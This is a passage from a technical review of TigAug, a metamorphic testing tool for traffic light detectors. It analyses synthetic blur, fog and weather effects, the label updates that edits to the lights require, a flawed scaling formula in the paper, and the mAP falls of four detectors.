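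The blur degrades the lit lamp more than the housing. Three lamps stacked in 24 pixels can each be at most 8 pixels high, and this example assumes that the lit one is also 8 pixels wide. The lamp then contributes at most 8/15, or 53 per cent, of any blurred pixel's value. For the red lamp from the previous example, with a nearly black housing and pale blue sky behind the housing, the gap between red and green at the lamp's centre falls from 200 to about 100.

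Vertical motion also makes it harder to tell from position which lamp is lit. If the red lamp at the top is lit, about a quarter of the pixel value at the yellow lamp's position now comes from the red lamp. Arrows are even more fragile because their strokes are only two or three pixels thick in a lamp 8 pixels wide, and blur across the strokes can erase the shape. The label is still "green left arrow", but the image may no longer contain enough information to tell an arrow from a round light.

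The same kernel does much less damage in LISA, so the same setting produces a much easier test there. Lamps in LISA average 22 to 30 pixels in height, depending on the state. A 15-pixel window fits entirely inside a lamp 22 pixels wide at 8 positions, so the 8 central columns keep the lamp's pure colour.

A 15-pixel smear looks severe for ordinary daytime driving, although how much a car's camera blurs an image depends on the camera. Suppose it has a 60-degree field of view spread evenly over 1280 pixels, and the car takes 4.5 seconds to make a right-angle turn. The view then sweeps 20 degrees, or about 427 pixels, per second, so a 15-pixel smear needs an exposure of 35 milliseconds. That is slightly longer than the interval between frames at 30 frames per second. Vibration or a faster turn could produce the same smear in less time.

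### Why fog depends on distance

Fog has two effects on an image. Its droplets scatter light out of the path between an object and the camera, and they scatter daylight into that path. The usual model combines them:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | the pixel's colour in fog |
| J | the colour the pixel would have in clear air |
| A | the colour of the fog itself |
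| t | the share of the object's light that reaches the camera |
| β | the density of the fog, per metre |
| d | the distance from the camera to the object, in metres |

For a very near object, t is close to 1 and the pixel keeps its colour. As distance increases, t falls towards 0 and the pixel takes on the colour of the fog. An overlay with uniform opacity uses the same formula, but t is the same for every pixel.

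The next table shows both effects on the red lamp, whose red and green values differ by 200 in clear air. The fog is grey, so it adds equally to all three colours and the difference becomes 200t, where t is the fraction of the lamp's light that passes through the fog. β is 0.03 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 100 metres.

| Distance to the lamp | t | Gap in real fog | Gap under a half-opaque overlay |
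|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.55 | 110 | 100 |
| 50 m | 0.22 | 45 | 100 |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 10 | 100 |

A uniform fog overlay is about right for a lamp 23 metres away, but at 100 metres it leaves ten times as much colour as real fog would. Distant lights also look small, which already makes them hard to detect, so the overlay makes the test too easy for the lights that real fog would obscure most. A cloudy pattern varies the fog at random, so a near light can end up behind thicker fog than a far one.

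Researchers can add weather effects to an image better when they know the distances in the scene. In 2018, Sakaridis and colleagues made the Foggy Cityscapes dataset by adding fog to street images according to depth. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on this dataset improved the segmentation of real foggy scenes.

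LISA and Bosch labels do not give distances, but a tester could estimate them from the heights of the labelled boxes. With the 60-degree camera from the blur example, a housing one metre tall would appear 55 pixels high at 20 metres and 24 pixels high at 46 metres. These estimates would let the tester set t separately for each light, but not for the rest of the scene.

Even the depth-based formula omits the glow that appears only around lamps. It treats everything in the scene as a surface whose light either reaches the camera directly or is lost, but some of a lamp's light reaches the camera after scattering off droplets near the direct path. Narasimhan and Nayar modelled this glow in *Shedding light on the weather* (2003), which *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) cites in its work on synthetic rain.

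The glow around a traffic light in fog could help or hurt a detector. It makes a red light look larger and tints the surrounding fog, which may make the light easier to notice. It can also fill the dark gaps around an arrow and blur the edge of the housing, so that the detector reports the wrong state or draws too large a box. TigAug adds fog without this glow, so its fog images cannot be used to test which effect occurs.

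### Scores in synthetic and real bad weather

The most direct evidence on whether such effects can stand in for real weather comes from *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025), which tested semantic segmentation models rather than traffic light detectors. These models assign a class such as road, car or person to every pixel.

All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. Agnihotri and colleagues applied 15 common corruptions to the 500 Cityscapes validation images and measured each model's score, the mean IoU between predicted and labelled regions. They used severity 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. They then scored the same models on ACDC, a set of real driving images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness,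 and calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed.

| Synthetic effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All ACDC images | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores lie on a straight rising line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Using each model's worst synthetic score instead of its mean gave a slightly higher overall correlation. Two other accuracy measures gave overall correlations between 0.688 and 0.858.

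Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions when comparing models, and even that researchers don't need to photograph those conditions. Their results for individual effects don't support that second claim. Synthetic frost, which lays a picture of frost over the image, predicted scores in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The weak result for night is less surprising, since changing the brightness affects the whole image evenly, while streetlamps and headlights stay bright in the dark.

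These correlations are also quite uncertain. The paper lists 26 combinations of network design and feature extractor for Cityscapes, and several are different sizes of the same model. If all 26 were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.65 for fog and from 0.72 to 0.94 for snow. The correlation is therefore probably higher for snow than for fog, but the estimate for fog is imprecise.

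This is moderately encouraging for TigAug's snow and discouraging for its fog, since both probably come from the same family of filters. But the evidence is indirect, because TigAug uses severity 2 and a segmentation score averages over many classes, most of which cover far more of the image than a traffic light does. The 15 corruptions also do not include rain or lens flare.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) extends this kind of test to 61 general object detectors and includes fog that accounts for depth. It tests the detectors only on synthetic effects, so it cannot show whether depth-based fog predicts performance in real fog better than fog that ignores depth.

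### Ranking models and checking one image

Suppose three detectors have these scores:

| Detector | Synthetic fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The correlation is exactly 1, so a buyer who used the synthetic test to choose a detector would correctly pick A. But the synthetic fog is far too easy, so anyone who took 0.60 as A's real performance would overestimate it by a factor of two.

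Equal scores in synthetic and real fog would not show that both affect a detector in the same way, because it could miss different lights in each. Of the same 100 red lights, it could miss 20 in synthetic fog and a completely different 20 in real fog.

A metamorphic test reports violations on particular images, so the detector needs to make the same errors on a synthetic image as on a real image of the same scene. Agnihotri and colleagues could not check this because their synthetic and real images show different scenes. A direct check would need photographs of the same junction in clear weather and in fog. The tester would add fog to the clear image, run the detector on both foggy versions and count how often it made the same error on both. The lights may have changed between the two visits, so the tester would also have to match their states. Lu and colleagues did not make this comparison.

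If a person can clearly see that the light is red in an altered image and the detector reports green, the detector has still made an error on that image, even if the fog looks artificial. How often the error would occur in real weather remains unknown.

### Weather from generative models

Generative image models can also add weather. Most current ones are diffusion models, which start from a noisy image and remove the noise in steps, guided by a text prompt such as "heavy rain with wet road surfaces". They can add effects that an overlay lacks, including wet roads, settled snow and reflections. A detector could mistake the reflection of a red lamp on a wet road for a second traffic light.

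Ruck and colleagues at the British company Advai measured the realism of such images. They took 40 clear-day images from ACDC and made foggy, rainy, snowy and night-time versions with two rule-based libraries, imgaug and albumentations, and four generative editors. Three AI models judged whether each image looked realistic and kept the rest of the scene intact. They also judged real bad-weather photographs, but only for realism. The table gives the share of positive judgments. Alibaba's Qwen Image Edit Plus was the best generative editor overall.

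| Condition | Rule-based libraries | Qwen | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 62 to 64% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Rain | 3 to 19% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Snow | 3 to 19% | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Night | 13 to 16% | 95.8% | 100% |

Across all four conditions, the judges accepted 94.8 per cent of Qwen's images and 26.3 per cent of imgaug's. No people judged the images, and the three judges differed in strictness. Google's Gemini accepted 1.3 per cent of the imgaug images, while the other two averaged 38.9 per cent. Ruck and colleagues got the same ranking of the four generative editors with every combination of judges they tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

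Rule-based fog looked fairly realistic to the judges but, in the correlations, predicted real performance poorly for segmentation models, while rule-based snow looked fake and predicted it well. Agnihotri and colleagues also note that their synthetic snow looks different from real snow to a human observer. The two studies may have used different filters, but the contrast suggests that a realistic appearance is a poor guide to whether an effect disturbs a model the way real weather does.

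Unlike overlays, generative editors can change the scene itself. Altered content was the only complaint about roughly two thirds of the rejected Qwen images, but about hardly any of the rejected imgaug images. For Qwen, this is about 3.5 per cent of all judgments, compared with about 10.5 per cent for OpenAI's editor. The true rate for traffic lights could be higher, because an average Bosch light fills only 0.03 per cent of its image and a judge looking at the whole street could easily miss a lamp that had changed colour.

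Newer systems add more complex weather, but some of the published evidence for these effects consists of example images. *RealWeather* (2026) uses a model trained on driving scenes to combine effects, such as dense snowfall over a road with large puddles. Its examples also show that glare in real images could cause unnatural rain or snow, a problem that an additional training stage reduced. A lit traffic light is a small source of glare, so a tester should check the area around each lamp closely.

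Several studies have tested driving models on images with AI-generated weather. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) proposed using such images for metamorphic tests in *AI-Augmented Metamorphic Testing for Comprehensive Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, and later tried the idea on a steering model in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. Their snow relation requires the steering model's output to stay nearly the same when Stable Diffusion XL adds snow to a simulator image. Violations, treated as crash warnings, flagged 141 of 196 crash cases but also 72 of 480 normal ones, so 66 per cent of the warnings were correct.

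Only 15 per cent of the warnings from DeepRoad, an older generative method, were correct, but its test included 3,901 normal cases. If the snow relation had raised false warnings at the same rate on that many normal cases, only about 19 per cent of its warnings would have been correct. Neither percentage measures how realistic the snow was.

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, did ask people about realism. They compared three ways to change the surroundings in images from a driving simulator:

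- Instruction editing changes the whole image according to a text.
- Inpainting keeps the road's pixels and redraws everything else.
- Inpainting with refinement then reworks the whole image, using the edges of the original as a guide.

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated inpainting with refinement the most realistic and instruction editing the least. Yet instruction editing exposed by far the most failures. In the three least familiar conditions, one steering model left the road or crashed 74 times with instruction editing, 10 times with inpainting and 4 times with inpainting and refinement. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the less realistic images may have misled the model. A high failure count is therefore weak evidence that a transformation is good, and may even be a sign that it is not.

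They left out rain and snow because a slippery road can change the correct steering. This reason does not apply to a traffic light detector, because a slippery road does not change the color of the light.

To catch images in which the road had changed shape, they used an automatic check that compares the road area before and after editing. They report that it wrongly passed 3 per cent of images, or 3 of the 87 pairs on which the human judges agreed. But only 23 of those pairs were invalid, so the check missed 13 per cent of the invalid pairs.

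In a later experiment with junctions, Baresi and colleagues also protected the traffic lights during inpainting and extended the check to them. Fog reduces a light's contrast and adds a glow, so an unedited light looks too clear in a foggy scene. The check also misses changes in a light's state, because it compares only the areas classed as "traffic light". During the simulation, a faster network redrew each camera image in full, so a lamp could change colour and the image would still pass. A test of a traffic light detector would need a separate check on the colour and shape of every lamp.

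## Changing the traffic light in the image

Accidentally changing a lamp's colour spoils a weather test, but TigAug's other five transformations change the traffic lights on purpose. This changes the correct output, so the tester has to edit the label to match, and a mistake in the label makes a good detector look bad.

| Edit | Lights affected | Change to the image | Change to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
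| Change colour | every red and green light | swaps red and green, then turns the light upside down | swaps red and green in the state |
| Move | a random selection | shifts the light sideways by its own width | adds the width to x₁ and x₂ |
| Add | one or more, up to half the original number | pastes a copy of a light and keeps the original | adds an entry for the copy |
| Rotate | a random selection | turns the light by 90 degrees | swaps the box's width and height, and changes the state of some arrows |
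| Scale | all | adds a border to the image and shrinks the result | shrinks and moves every box |

### Cutting out and pasting back

Scaling works on the whole image. The other four edits share one procedure, which Lu and colleagues describe in five steps:

1. Cut out the rectangle inside the light's labelled box.
2. Fill the hole with Photoshop's content-aware patch, which invents a background from the surrounding pixels.
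3. Alter the cut-out light.
4. Paste it into the image and blend its edges.
5. Update the label.

Moving a traffic light skips step 3, because the light stays the same. Adding a light also skips step 2, because the original light stays where it is. Changing a light's colour is the slowest edit, taking up to 3.03 seconds per image.

For step 4, Lu and colleagues give Poisson blending as an example. It keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels inside the patch but forces the patch's edge to match its new surroundings. The seam disappears, but the light can pick up a tint. Suppose the labelled box includes a thin margin of background, and the light moves from a background of grey cloud (150, 150, 150) to one of blue sky (110, 150, 210). The edge must lose 40 units of red and gain 60 of blue, and the blend applies the same correction to every pixel in the patch. A lamp pixel of (240,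 40, 30) becomes (200, 40, 90), which is crimson. The label "red" is still right, but the test now partly checks whether the detector can handle an odd shade of red. TigAug moves lights only a short way, so the two backgrounds are usually more alike than in this example.

### What an outdated label does

The round red light in the junction image is 30 pixels wide and 42 high. The next table shows how a perfect detector would score on it if the tester edited the image but forgot to update the label.

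| Edit | Correct output | Result against the old label |
|---|---|---|
| Change colour | green, same box | box right, state wrong |
| Move | red, 30 pixels further right | IoU 0, so one missed light and one false detection |
| Add | red, plus a second red light beside it | one false detection |
| Rotate | red, 42 pixels wide and 30 high | IoU 0.56, correct at two of mAP's ten thresholds |

Rotation affects small lights more. For a Bosch light of 11 by 24 pixels, the IoU between the upright box and the rotated one is 0.30, so the detection fails at every threshold.

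An outdated label does the most harm after a colour change, because the test then also accepts wrong answers. If a red light is recoloured but its label isn't updated, a detector that still reports red passes the test.

If the original label is wrong, a correct update still produces a wrong label. For example, LISA contains a round red light labelled "stop left". TigAug would turn it green and label it "go left", and a detector that correctly reported a round green light would fail the test.

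Some datasets have more labels to update. Ulm University's *DriveU Traffic Light Dataset* also labels a light's orientation and its pictogram, the symbol on the lamp. Together with other attributes, these give the dataset 344 distinct classes. A rotated light would need a new orientation label as well as a new box, and a rotated arrow might need a new pictogram label.

### Hue shift and flat paint

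Bai and colleagues recoloured traffic lights before TigAug did. Their metamorphic relation, as summarised in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), is that when a light changes colour, the recognition result should change correspondingly. This is TigAug's changed-output relation, limited to colour. According to Lu and colleagues, Bai's team labelled the bulb of each light and painted it a single colour, such as pure red (255, 0, 0). Neither account includes the number of errors Bai's team found.

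TigAug instead changes the hue in HSV, a colour system like HSL but with value, or brightness, in place of lightness. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, where red is at 0 degrees and green at 120. Lu and colleagues do not give the exact angle of their shift, so the table uses 120 degrees as an illustration. It shows the effect on three pixels of a red light, next to the effect of Bai and colleagues' method with pure green paint.

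| Pixel | Original | Hue shift | Flat paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed centre of the lamp | 250, 250, 250 | 250, 250, 250 | 0, 255, 0 |
| Rest of the lamp | 240, 40, 30 | 30, 240, 40 | 0, 255, 0 |
| Red glow on the housing | 90, 25, 20 | 20, 90, 25 | 90, 25, 20 |

The hue shift recolours the glow but keeps the white centre and the shading. Flat paint produces a uniform green disc with a red glow around it. The paint would also cover any arrow if the labelled bulb were the whole disc. Neither method recolours light outside the labelled box, such as a reflection on a wet road.

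Lu and colleagues argue that the hue shift looks more realistic than flat paint and saves the work of labelling bulbs. It certainly saves that work. The claim about realism is plausible, but they did not run the detectors on both kinds of image. Flat paint might make a test too easy, because the colour is so pure, or too hard, because the lamp looks unlike any in the training images.

Recolouring a red lamp green would leave the green lamp at the top of the housing, where the red one belongs, so TigAug also turns the light upside down. This moves the lit lamp to the bottom, but it also puts the hoods that normally shade the lamps underneath them.

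The edit doesn't change yellow lights or create new ones, although yellow is one of the scarcest states in both datasets. Shifting a red lamp's hue to yellow would be easy, but the yellow lamp sits in the middle of the housing, and flipping the light upside down only swaps the top and bottom. To create more yellow lights, a tester would have to move the lit lamp to the middle.

TigAug recolours every red and green light in the image, so that two lights for the same direction still match. In an anonymous draft from 2023, Lu and colleagues recoloured only a random selection, which could leave one light of a pair red and the other green. Mismatched lights are unrealistic, but they could reveal that a detector relies on one light to predict the state of its neighbour, a fault that recolouring all the lights together would hide.

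### Arrows that point the wrong way

A round lamp looks the same upside down, but an arrow does not, and the result depends on whether "upside down" means a mirror image or a half-turn.

| Source | Mirrored top to bottom | Turned by 180 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Up arrow | points down | points down |
| Left arrow | points left | points right |
| Lit lamp at the left end of a horizontal light | stays at the left end | moves to the right end |

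Mirroring the traffic light top to bottom works for a left arrow in a vertical housing, but it leaves a recoloured lamp at the wrong end of a horizontal housing. Rotating the light by 180 degrees puts the lamp in the right place in both housings but makes a left arrow point right. Both changes make an up arrow point down, which none of LISA's states describes.

Lu and colleagues mention arrows as a special case and say that "stop left" lights become "go left" lights. The new label is correct if the arrow still points left, but they describe no step that turns the arrow back.

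LISA's list of states includes "go forward" but no "stop forward", so a green up arrow that turns red has no exact label. The nearest choice, "stop", normally describes a round red light.

Rotation raises the same difficulty. TigAug turns vertical lights 90 degrees anticlockwise and horizontal ones 90 degrees clockwise, which keeps the red lamp at the top or on the left but also turns the arrows.

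| Arrow in the source image | Vertical housing, turned anticlockwise | Horizontal housing, turned clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Up | points left | points right |
| Left | points down | points up |
| Right | points up | points down |

Lu and colleagues relabel a rotated "go left" light as "go straight". The table shows that this is correct if the light starts out horizontal. If it starts out vertical, the rotated arrow points down, so a detector that fails to report "go straight" has made no error. Rotating a vertical "go forward" light makes its arrow point left, so its label should change to "go left", but Lu and colleagues do not mention this case.

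Wrong arrow labels could distort mAP out of proportion to the small number of arrows, because every state counts equally in mAP and four of LISA's seven states are arrows. If a detector has an AP of 0.6 for every state and wrong labels reduce the four arrow scores to 0, its mAP falls from 0.6 to 0.26, a drop of 57 per cent, even though the detector performs as well as before. This is a worst case, since TigAug rotates only some of the lights and the rest keep their correct labels. The size of the effect still matters because rotation caused the largest fall in mAP of all twelve transformations.

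The 2023 draft of the paper describes rotation without mentioning arrows, while the 2025 version includes the new labels for them. The average fall in mAP after rotation is 63.9 per cent in both, although the average for all five traffic light edits changed from 38.1 to 36.5 per cent. New arrow labels would probably have changed the rotation figure at least slightly. Either the first experiments already included them, or Lu and colleagues did not repeat the rotation experiment. Readers could check the released code to find out which labels they used.

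A tester can avoid the problem by rotating only round lights. To include arrows, the tester could rotate the housing and then turn each lamp back within it, so that a left arrow still points left. The label would then keep the same state, and only its bounding box would change.

### The order of the lamps

The rotation edit also assumes that horizontal signals have red on the left. This is the usual order in the United States, where both datasets come from, but in Japan, for example, red is on the right. TigAug would turn a vertical Japanese light into a horizontal one with the lamps in the wrong order, and a horizontal Japanese light into a vertical one with red at the bottom.

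The colour of the lit lamp would still be correct, so a person could read the light. A detector that misread it might be relying on the lamp's position, which is useful when glare or fog washes out the colour. In that case, the violation would reveal this reliance without showing that the detector would fail on a real Japanese signal. A tester in Japan should reverse both turns.

### Moving a light and adding a copy

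TigAug moves a traffic light by exactly its own width. Lu and colleagues chose this short distance to keep the light on its support and clear of neighbouring lights. This works well for a light on a long horizontal arm, but a light fixed to an upright pole would end up in the air beside the pole.

The rule allows lights to overlap. If another light hangs less than one width to the right, the moved light covers part of it. Both lights are still labelled at full size, but the detector may miss the covered one because too little of it is visible, as a person could. Checking the new box for overlap with the others before pasting would prevent this.

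Moving a traffic light even slightly can change where it falls on the network's grid of cells. After five rounds of pooling, each value covers a cell 32 pixels wide. If a light 11 pixels wide moves by its own width, it may shift from the middle of a cell to the border between two. A good detector should find the light in either position.

An added light is a copy of one already in the image, with the same state. This is realistic because many junctions repeat a signal in case a driver cannot see one of the lights. Lu and colleagues expect the detector to find the copy as well as the originals. *AutoMT* also adds lights to road scenes but checks a driving model instead of a detector. In one example, it adds a red light at a junction the car is approaching, and the car should slow down.

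### MetaOD and the objects that should stay the same

Wang's tool for general object detectors, MetaOD, also adds objects to photographs but ignores whether the detector finds them. It checks only the objects that were there before. Wang writes the relation as

E(d[i], d[i′] − o).

Here d is the detector, i is the source image, i′ is the altered image and o is the detection of the added object. The output for the altered image, with o removed from the list, should match the output for the source image. Wang leaves the added object out of the comparison because an unnatural blend with the background could affect the detection.

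MetaOD works in three stages:

1. Extraction. A segmentation network called YOLACT cuts objects out of other photographs along their outlines. TigAug, by contrast, cuts out whole rectangles.
2. Selection. The tool discards the smallest 90 per cent of the cut-outs in each category. From the rest, it picks the one whose pixels most resemble the objects of that category in the source image, and resizes it to their average size.
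3. Insertion. The tool pastes the object close to an existing one without overlapping anything. If this causes an error, it moves the object towards the centre of the existing objects and tests again, to get more varied images that still cause errors.

Wang tested four commercial services, from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and four openly available detectors. Of 292,206 altered images, 38,345 (13.1 per cent) caused errors, and the rate for individual detectors ranged from 10.5 to 15.6 per cent. In one street scene, a detector no longer found a cyclist and several cars after MetaOD added another vehicle. In all the failures that Wang checked by hand, the detector had missed an object or reported one that was not there, rather than assigning a wrong class or placing a box badly.

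MetaOD searches for insertion positions that cause errors, so these rates do not predict how often the detectors fail on ordinary photographs. In a trial on 50 photographs, pasting a bird close to an existing object caused 2,529 errors across the eight detectors, while pasting it at random caused 1,454. *Metamorphic Object Insertion for Testing Object Detection Systems* (Wang and Su, 2020) also reports that retraining one model on altered images that had caused errors raised its mAP from 9.3 to 10.5 out of 100.

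Nobody has published MetaOD's test on traffic light detectors, but its relation would suit TigAug's added lights, which also sit close to existing ones. A tester could report errors on the copies separately from errors on the original lights. If the detector misses a copy, the cause may be a visible paste mark. An original light keeps its pixels and label, so a mistake in editing them cannot explain why the detector no longer finds it. The nearby paste mark might still have had an influence, but losing an original light is stronger evidence of a fault than missing a copy.

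Removing a light would be another useful edit. *ObjTest*, a tool tested on three sizes of YOLOv5, can insert, remove and replace objects. TigAug already performs most of the steps for removal. It would only need to stop after filling the hole and delete the light's label. A detector that still reported a light there would be either hallucinating one or reacting to traces of the fill. Running this test first would show how much the fill affects the detector before the tester relies on the fill for other edits.

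### Making the whole image smaller

The last edit shrinks every light by shrinking the whole scene. TigAug enlarges the canvas, uses Photoshop to fill the new border with a continuation of the scene, and scales the result down to the original size. For a 16:9 image, Lu and colleagues give the example of adding 320 pixels to the width and 180 to the height.

TigAug shrinks the traffic light and its surroundings by the same factor to imitate a photograph taken from further away, but the result is closer to the effect of a wider lens. If the car carrying the camera backs up 10 metres, a light that was 40 metres ahead shrinks to 40/50, or 0.8, of its former size in the image, while a parked car that was 10 metres ahead shrinks to 10/20, or 0.5. The difference hardly matters for a detector that relies mainly on the light itself.

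Every box must shrink and move along with the scene. For a 1280 by 720 image, the canvas grows to 1600 by 900, so the factor is 1280/1600, or 0.8. If the canvas grows evenly on all sides, it gains 160 pixels on the left and 90 at the top. A light with its centre at (x, y) therefore moves to

x′ = 0.8 × (x + 160), y′ = 0.8 × (y + 90).

A light centred at (610, 220) moves to (616, 248) because the whole scene shrinks towards the middle of the image, at (640, 360). Each light moves a fifth of the way to that point, so lights near the corners of the image move the most.

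The formula that Lu and colleagues print gives a different result. It leaves the centre of the box where it was and multiplies the width by w/(w + 320) and the height by h/(h + 180). They define w and h as the width and height of the bounding box, so for a light 30 pixels wide, the width factor is 30/350, or about 0.09. Both factors would be the correct 0.8 if w and h were the width and height of the image.

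The next table compares the resulting boxes for a light of 30 by 42 pixels. The last column is each box's IoU with the light's true box in the shrunken image.

| Label | Centre | Width × height | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (616, 248) | 24 × 33.6 | 1 |
| Not updated | (610, 220) | 30 × 42 | 0.11 |
| Printed formula with the image's width and height | (610, 220) | 24 × 33.6 | 0.07 |
| Printed formula as defined | (610, 220) | 2.6 × 7.9 | 0 |

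The centre is also wrong, so correcting the definition of w and h is not enough. Moving the border cannot fix this, because shrinking an image always brings the lights in it closer together.

The published scores suggest that the experiments used a different calculation. With the formula as defined, the labelled boxes would be so small that no correct detection of a normal traffic light could reach an IoU of 0.5, and mAP would fall to 0. If the formula used the image's width and height but kept the centre fixed, only lights near the middle of the image could still count as found. But scaling lowered mAP by 17.1 per cent on average, the smallest fall of the twelve transformations, so the error is probably only in the text, where it has remained since Lu and colleagues' 2023 draft. Anyone reproducing the edit from the paper should use the corrected formula and draw the new boxes on a few altered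 images to check that they fit the lights.

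## Results on four detectors, before and after retraining

Lu and colleagues applied the twelve transformations to 36,265 LISA images and 10,300 Bosch images, and measured how well YOLOv5, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and SSD found the traffic lights in the original and altered images. All four detectors scored lower on the altered images, for every transformation and on both datasets. Retraining with some of the altered images recovered much of the loss.

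### Images and models

Each dataset was split 4:1:1 into training, validation and test images. Developers monitor training with the validation images and score the finished model with the test images.

| | LISA | Bosch |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 36,265 | 10,300 |
| Training | about 24,200 | about 6,900 |
| Validation | about 6,000 | about 1,700 |
| Test | 6,166 | about 1,700 |

Lu and colleagues trained each of the four detectors separately on each dataset, using only real training images, which gave eight original models. They then scored every model on the real test images and on twelve altered versions of them, one for each transformation. The score is mAP averaged over ten IoU thresholds. They first released the study in February 2023, which helps to explain why the detectors are old.

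Lu and colleagues write in the 2023 draft that they removed images without traffic lights, but in the 2025 version that they kept them for training and testing and skipped them only when editing lights. The image counts support the draft. Bosch has 13,427 images, of which 3,127 have no labels according to Dataset Ninja. This leaves exactly the 10,300 that Lu and colleagues used. For LISA, Dataset Ninja counts 43,016 images, of which 6,626 have no labels. This leaves 36,390, only 125 more than they used. They also removed duplicates, which could account for the difference.

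If the draft is right, the experiment probably underestimates false detections. Much of the time, a car has no traffic light in view, and any light a detector reports then is an error. Images of such stretches of road would best show how often a detector mistakes tail lights, shop signs and street lamps for signals.

### Eight scores and one headline

The next table gives each model's mAP on the real test images and its average mAP over the twelve altered versions.

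| Dataset | Detector | Real images | Altered images | Fall | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | YOLOv5 | 0.615 | 0.422 | 0.193 | 31.4% |
| LISA | YOLOX | 0.624 | 0.426 | 0.198 | 31.7% |
| LISA | Faster R-CNN | 0.459 | 0.212 | 0.247 | 53.9% |
| LISA | SSD | 0.315 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 46.7% |
| Bosch | YOLOv5 | 0.283 | 0.163 | 0.120 | 42.4% |
| Bosch | YOLOX | 0.220 | 0.156 | 0.064 | 29.1% |
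| Bosch | Faster R-CNN | 0.155 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 48.0% |
| Bosch | SSD | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.020 | 35.4% |

The headline fall of 39.8 per cent is the plain mean of the last column:

(31.4 + 31.7 + 53.9 + 46.7 + 42.4 + 29.1 + 48.0 + 35.4) / 8 = 39.8.

This mean gives every model the same weight, however well it worked on real images. SSD on Bosch scored only 0.057 on real images, so it hardly worked even before they were altered. Its fall of 0.020 raises the mean more than YOLOv5's fall of 0.193 on LISA, because SSD lost about 35% of its original score and YOLOv5 lost about 31% of its 0.615.

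The weighting makes little difference here. Without SSD on Bosch, the mean fall is 40.5 per cent. Averaging the scores before calculating the fall gives a drop from 0.341 to 0.208, or 39.0 per cent. The headline figure is therefore a fair summary of the eight models, although their individual falls range from 29.1 to 53.9 per cent.

The low starting scores on Bosch are partly due to the size of the lights, and the labels may also contribute. Some states, such as a red light for "straight or left", have only one example in Bosch's training images, yet each state counts equally in mAP. Lu and colleagues do not say whether they merged these rare states into plain red and green. If they kept them separate, a detector that never learned a state from its one example would score 0 for it.

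The alterations did not change the ranking of the detectors. On LISA, YOLOX is slightly ahead of YOLOv5 on both real and altered images, followed by Faster R-CNN, then SSD. On Bosch, YOLOv5 leads YOLOX on both kinds of image, and the other two follow in the same order. Someone choosing among these four by average score would have made the same choice without the altered images. However, testing only on real images would not have revealed that Faster R-CNN loses about half its score on altered ones in both datasets.

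### Which transformations lowered the scores most

Lu and colleagues report average falls for four individual transformations and for the three groups. The other rows in this table follow from the group averages by subtraction. For example, the average fall is 42.6 per cent across the four weather effects and 50.3 per cent for fog alone, so the average for rain, snow and lens flare must be about 40 per cent.

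| Transformation | Average relative fall in mAP |
|---|---|
| Rotation | 63.9% |
| Motion blur | 63.5% |
| Fog | 50.3% |
| Rain, snow and lens flare | about 40% |
| Colour change, moving and adding | about 34% |
| Overexposure and underexposure | about 31% |
| Scaling | 17.1% |

Each figure depends on how strong Lu and colleagues made the effect, so the order of the figures doesn't show which effects are most dangerous. With a 5-pixel blur kernel instead of a 15-pixel one, for example, motion blur would almost certainly rank lower.

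Lu and colleagues conclude that the detectors are more prone to errors under weather effects (an average of 42.6 per cent) and camera effects (41.8 per cent) than under edits to the lights (36.5 per cent). For camera effects, this conclusion depends on motion blur. Without it, the camera group averages about 31 per cent, below the average for edits to the lights.

The average for a transformation can also combine very different results. The next table shows the smallest and largest fall for each detector across both datasets and all twelve transformations, as a percentage of the detector's score on real images from the same dataset.

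| Detector | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.031 (11%), underexposure on Bosch | 0.443 (72%), rotation on LISA |
| YOLOX | 0.013 (6%), fog on Bosch | 0.464 (74%), rotation on LISA |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.026 (17%), underexposure on Bosch | 0.388 (85%), fog on LISA |
| SSD | 0.005 (9%), underexposure on Bosch | 0.212 (67%), rotation on LISA |

The same fog setting hardly affected YOLOX on Bosch but reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN on LISA from 0.459 to 0.071, so the average of 50.3 per cent is not representative of either result.

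To rank dangers, a tester would need to know how often each condition occurs on the road and how strong it usually is. The tester could start by running each effect at several strengths and reporting the mildest that lowers the score by, say, a tenth. If the strengths were in physical units, such as metres of visibility or milliseconds of exposure, an engineer could compare that strength with weather records or the camera's specifications.

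### Are rotated lights a fair test?

Rotation caused the largest average fall, but most of the training images probably contained no horizontal traffic lights. Both datasets come from California, where vertical signals are normal. Waymo's *Getting the green light in Austin* (2016) describes the same gap in real driving. Traffic lights are typically vertical in Mountain View, the company's home town, which is near where Bosch recorded its images. When Waymo chose Austin, Texas, for its next tests, it found most lights there were horizontal and collected more traffic light data before its cars drove themselves there.

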